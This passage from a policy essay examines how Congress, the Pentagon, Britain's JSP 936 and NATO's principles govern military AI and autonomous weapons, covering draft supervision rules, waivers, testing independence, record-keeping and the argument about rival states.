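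President Trump ordered another revision on 5 June 2026, giving the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, and also required a review every year. By early December, no revised text was public. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have changed the rules without publishing them; Trump's memorandum allows for a classified annex. Some members of Congress should know which, because a 2023 law requires the defense secretary to notify the defense committees of any change within 30 days and explain the reasons. The Congressional Research Service describes the law in *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

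Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat and former Marine, objected to the short deadline in a letter to Hegseth, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*. His best argument was that haste could weaken America's own military power. A hastily fielded weapon might kill allied troops, or civilians in a country that hosts American forces, and that country might then close its bases or airspace to U.S. forces. An enemy who understood this would have a reason to trick the weapon into such an attack.

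Horowitz was less worried about the revision because he trusts the armed forces to insist on reliable weapons. That trust is more reasonable for failures that would harm their own side than for mistakes that kill foreign civilians.

### What Congress drafted

Congress can make rules harder to change by writing them into law. It usually does so in the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which is one of the few bills it reliably passes.

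In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft for fiscal year 2027 that would turn the directive's review process into law, according to Arms Control Today. Operators would have to be able to supervise each system, intervene, and end an attack. Each system would need a fail-safe that allows manual control, and would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets. The Pentagon would set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. It could not use AI to make any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

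The nuclear ban would change the least, because American presidents already have strong reasons to keep the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves. It would also let the Pentagon use AI in choosing nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to forbid.

The Senate draft's supervision rule could change much more. The directive permits autonomous weapons that nobody can supervise in flight. Read strictly, the draft would rule out a drone that picks its own target after jamming cuts its link to the operator. The committee probably did not intend this, since it also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies, but the conflict between the two provisions would leave officials room to interpret the rule loosely.

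The draft repeats the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining it. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) finds that none of the separate Senate bills that preceded the draft specifies how much time, information or independence an operator needs. Gillibrand's bill would send uncertain or anomalous outputs to a person for extra review. That would not have saved the school in Minab if the software had not flagged the old record as uncertain or anomalous, but a required comparison with a recent image might have.

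The House draft is less detailed. Basumallik and colleagues report that it would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and would require procedures to identify who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending a use of force. But it covers "artificial intelligence-enabled systems" as well as autonomous ones, so it could apply to software that helps to plan attacks and select targets. According to NOTUS, the Senate draft also addresses planning, and would forbid using AI to plan attacks without appropriate human judgment. The House requirement would be easier to check, because an investigator can establish whether a strike had a named commander, whereas lawyers could argue for years about whether the commander's judgment was appropriate.

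On 8 December, the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text based on the two armed services committees' work. The procurement and research titles of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) include standards for autonomous counter-drone weapons and autonomy requirements for uncrewed ships. They also address the availability of the operational testing office's annual reports, which that office had unlinked from its website in July. The Senate's rules for autonomous weapons are not in these titles but may still be elsewhere in the bill, because the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026) also placed them outside its procurement and research titles. When it was released, the negotiated bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

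### Britain and NATO

Britain's equivalent is JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers military AI in general, so it applies to software that recommends targets as well as to weapons. Each main part of the ministry must appoint a senior officer responsible for the ethical use of AI. Project teams have to assess ethical risks throughout a system's life and refer the most serious ones to more senior people.

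In 2021, NATO's members agreed on six principles, promising that their use of AI would be lawful, accountable, explainable and traceable, reliable, and governable, and that they would take steps to reduce bias. Governable means, among other things, that people can detect unintended behaviour and switch a system off. NATO later created a review board to work on a certification standard, but each government applies the principles to its own forces.

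| Rule | Does it cover software that recommends targets? | Who enforces it? | Who can relax it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | No | Senior Pentagon officials | The Pentagon, by waiver or revision |
| Senate draft | Partly | The Pentagon, with its independent testing office | Congress, though the Pentagon's waiver might survive |
| House draft | Probably | The Pentagon, under a policy it would write | The Pentagon, within limits set by Congress |
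| Britain's JSP 936 | Yes | The Ministry of Defence | The Ministry of Defence |
| NATO's principles | Yes | Each member government | Each member government, in practice |

No public case shows that JSP 936 or NATO's principles delayed or stopped a system. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025 and said the purchase was one of the fastest in its history, taking only six months from setting out the requirement. The system may still have been tested well, but NATO did not publish accuracy figures that would let outsiders judge.

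The American record is no clearer, because the Pentagon has disclosed little about how it applies its directive to particular weapons, as DefenseScoop notes. Congress receives annual reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. If there have been no refusals, reviewers may be approving everything, or developers may be dropping weak proposals before review. Britain and NATO could answer this question for their own systems by publishing how many they had reviewed, changed and rejected, without naming them.

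### Statutes and waivers

The Pentagon can rewrite or waive its own directive, but it can waive a statute only if Congress has allowed it. Turning the review into law would therefore protect it from officials who want to waive it to save time, including those who believe that delay is the greater danger.

Passing a law does not ensure compliance, however. The Pentagon missed the deadlines for three AI bodies required by the previous defence act. In Responsible Statecraft's *Lawmakers pump brakes on military AI*, the anthropologist Roberto González asks what would happen to military personnel who broke the proposed laws. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association defends the strict exceptions in two of the Senate bills, but concedes that the Pentagon "will always find a way to get around Congress" if it is determined to.

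Whether the rules hold depends largely on who must act before a weapon can be exempted from them. At present, the deputy secretary can waive the review and tell Congress afterwards, and the weapon stays in use unless Congress acts. A bill by Senator Elissa Slotkin would let the defense secretary waive limits on autonomous weapons only after showing that there were extraordinary circumstances. Gillibrand's bill would bar the Pentagon from using a fully autonomous weapon unless Congress first passed a joint resolution.

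John Ramming Chappell of the Center for Civilians in Conflict prefers that Congress vote in advance on systems that could kill civilians with little human involvement. A vote would be much harder to evade than a notice. It could also take weeks that a force under attack does not have, although Gillibrand would exempt systems for defensive purposes. A few weeks' wait matters little for a new offensive weapon that takes years to develop. A short waiver that expired unless Congress renewed it would be more practical for an urgent change to a weapon already in combat.

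### Testers, records and money

The reviewers' independence matters as much as the legal status of the review. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, takes part in the first review of an autonomous weapon, and his office also runs the Barrier Removal Board. He may judge each weapon fairly, but the Pentagon has made him responsible for removing the kind of delay that a refusal would cause.

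The Senate draft gives the testing work to the operational testing office, which does not have to deliver weapons on time. But Arms Control Today reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. If Congress assigned the work without restoring the money, the office would have to test fewer systems or test them less thoroughly.

Congress can also weaken a testing rule by defining its scope too narrowly. The previous defence act requires the Pentagon to assess its major AI systems, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that this covers only systems with at least 500 users a year. Maven easily qualifies, but a new targeting model used by a 20-person cell would not, however many strikes the cell prepared. A threshold based on what the software can do, such as nominating people or buildings for attack, would cover that model.

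Record-keeping is easier to defend against pressure for speed because software can do it without delaying a strike, so a unit short of time gains little by turning it off. Records also make it harder to blame the wrong cause later. Just Security cites reports that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike on the Minab school. If the records showed when a warning appeared, who saw it and what they did next, investigators could quickly confirm or reject that account.

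The Senate's repository of near misses would also be useful because an operator who stops a bad strike knows about it at once. If reviewers stop one strike a week because the software relies on old data, the Pentagon can look for the fault before it kills anyone. Operators will report such cases only if doing so does not damage their careers. The records would be of little use to outsiders if they stayed secret, so an independent office would need the kind of access the Securities and Exchange Commission had in the Knight Capital case.

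Congress can apply pressure most directly through funding. The Senate bill would limit travel funds for the under secretary for research and engineering, and would withhold money until the Pentagon reports on and revises a process for buying software. The negotiated bill would bar trainee pilots from flying the T-7, a training jet, until the Air Force finishes testing and corrective work. Congress could similarly withhold money for using a targeting model in combat until the model passes an independent test.

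Hegseth's January strategy ties funding mainly to use and mission results, so a project leader in a hurry sees a long test as a threat to the budget. A rule that released the money only after the test would make the leader want to start testing early. The leader would also want an easy test, so somebody else would have to set it.

Slotkin's bill offers a possible standard, which according to Just Security would require proof that AI systems for using force make no more errors than trained human operators. Maven would fail that standard on its last public score. Congress would also have to specify how much proof is enough. Suppose human analysts are wrong 16 percent of the time, as they were in the Army's 2024 evaluation, and a new system makes 40 errors in 300 trials, or 13 percent. Testers could not be 95 percent confident that the system was better, because a system with a true error rate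 of 16 percent would do at least that well about one time in eight. They could be that confident if the system had the same error rate over more trials, such as 133 errors in 1,000.

### Rules that age and rivals who ignore them

Senator Mike Rounds, a South Dakota Republican, told NOTUS that any policy on AI may be outdated within six months. This is a serious objection to writing technical limits into law. By the time an act takes effect, every model might pass the benchmark it requires, or engineers might have stopped using the testing method it names.

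The objection is much weaker for rules about what people must be able to do. Operators will still need to stop a weapon in six months, and investigators will still need to know why it chose a target. The standard of appropriate human judgment has survived since 2012, though partly because it is so vague. Congress could put lasting duties like these in the statute and let an independent office update the tests.

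Basumallik and colleagues suggest that a detailed law should expire after one or two years, so that Congress has to revisit it. This would stop an obsolete rule from lasting for decades, but a good rule would also lapse if Congress were deadlocked. A safer version would require Congress to vote on updating the technical limits but keep the duties to test, record and supervise in force until Congress replaced them.

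The other objection is that neither a statute nor JSP 936 can restrain Russia or China. Rounds also said that policy has to take account of what adversaries are doing. This objection may be decisive against a limit on autonomy itself. If a rival's drones can choose targets while jammed and American drones have to turn back, American troops may die because of the rule.

But most of the rules in these drafts would not require an army to fight more slowly. Target records and incident reports take almost no time during a strike. Testing delays the first use of a weapon, but it also finds faults that an enemy could exploit, as Russia did by jamming Switchblade drones. A government has reason to keep such rules even if its rivals have none. The hard cases are rules that require a person to approve or supervise an attack when the enemy's weapons need no such approval. The disadvantage of obeying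 those rules depends on how much faster the rival becomes.
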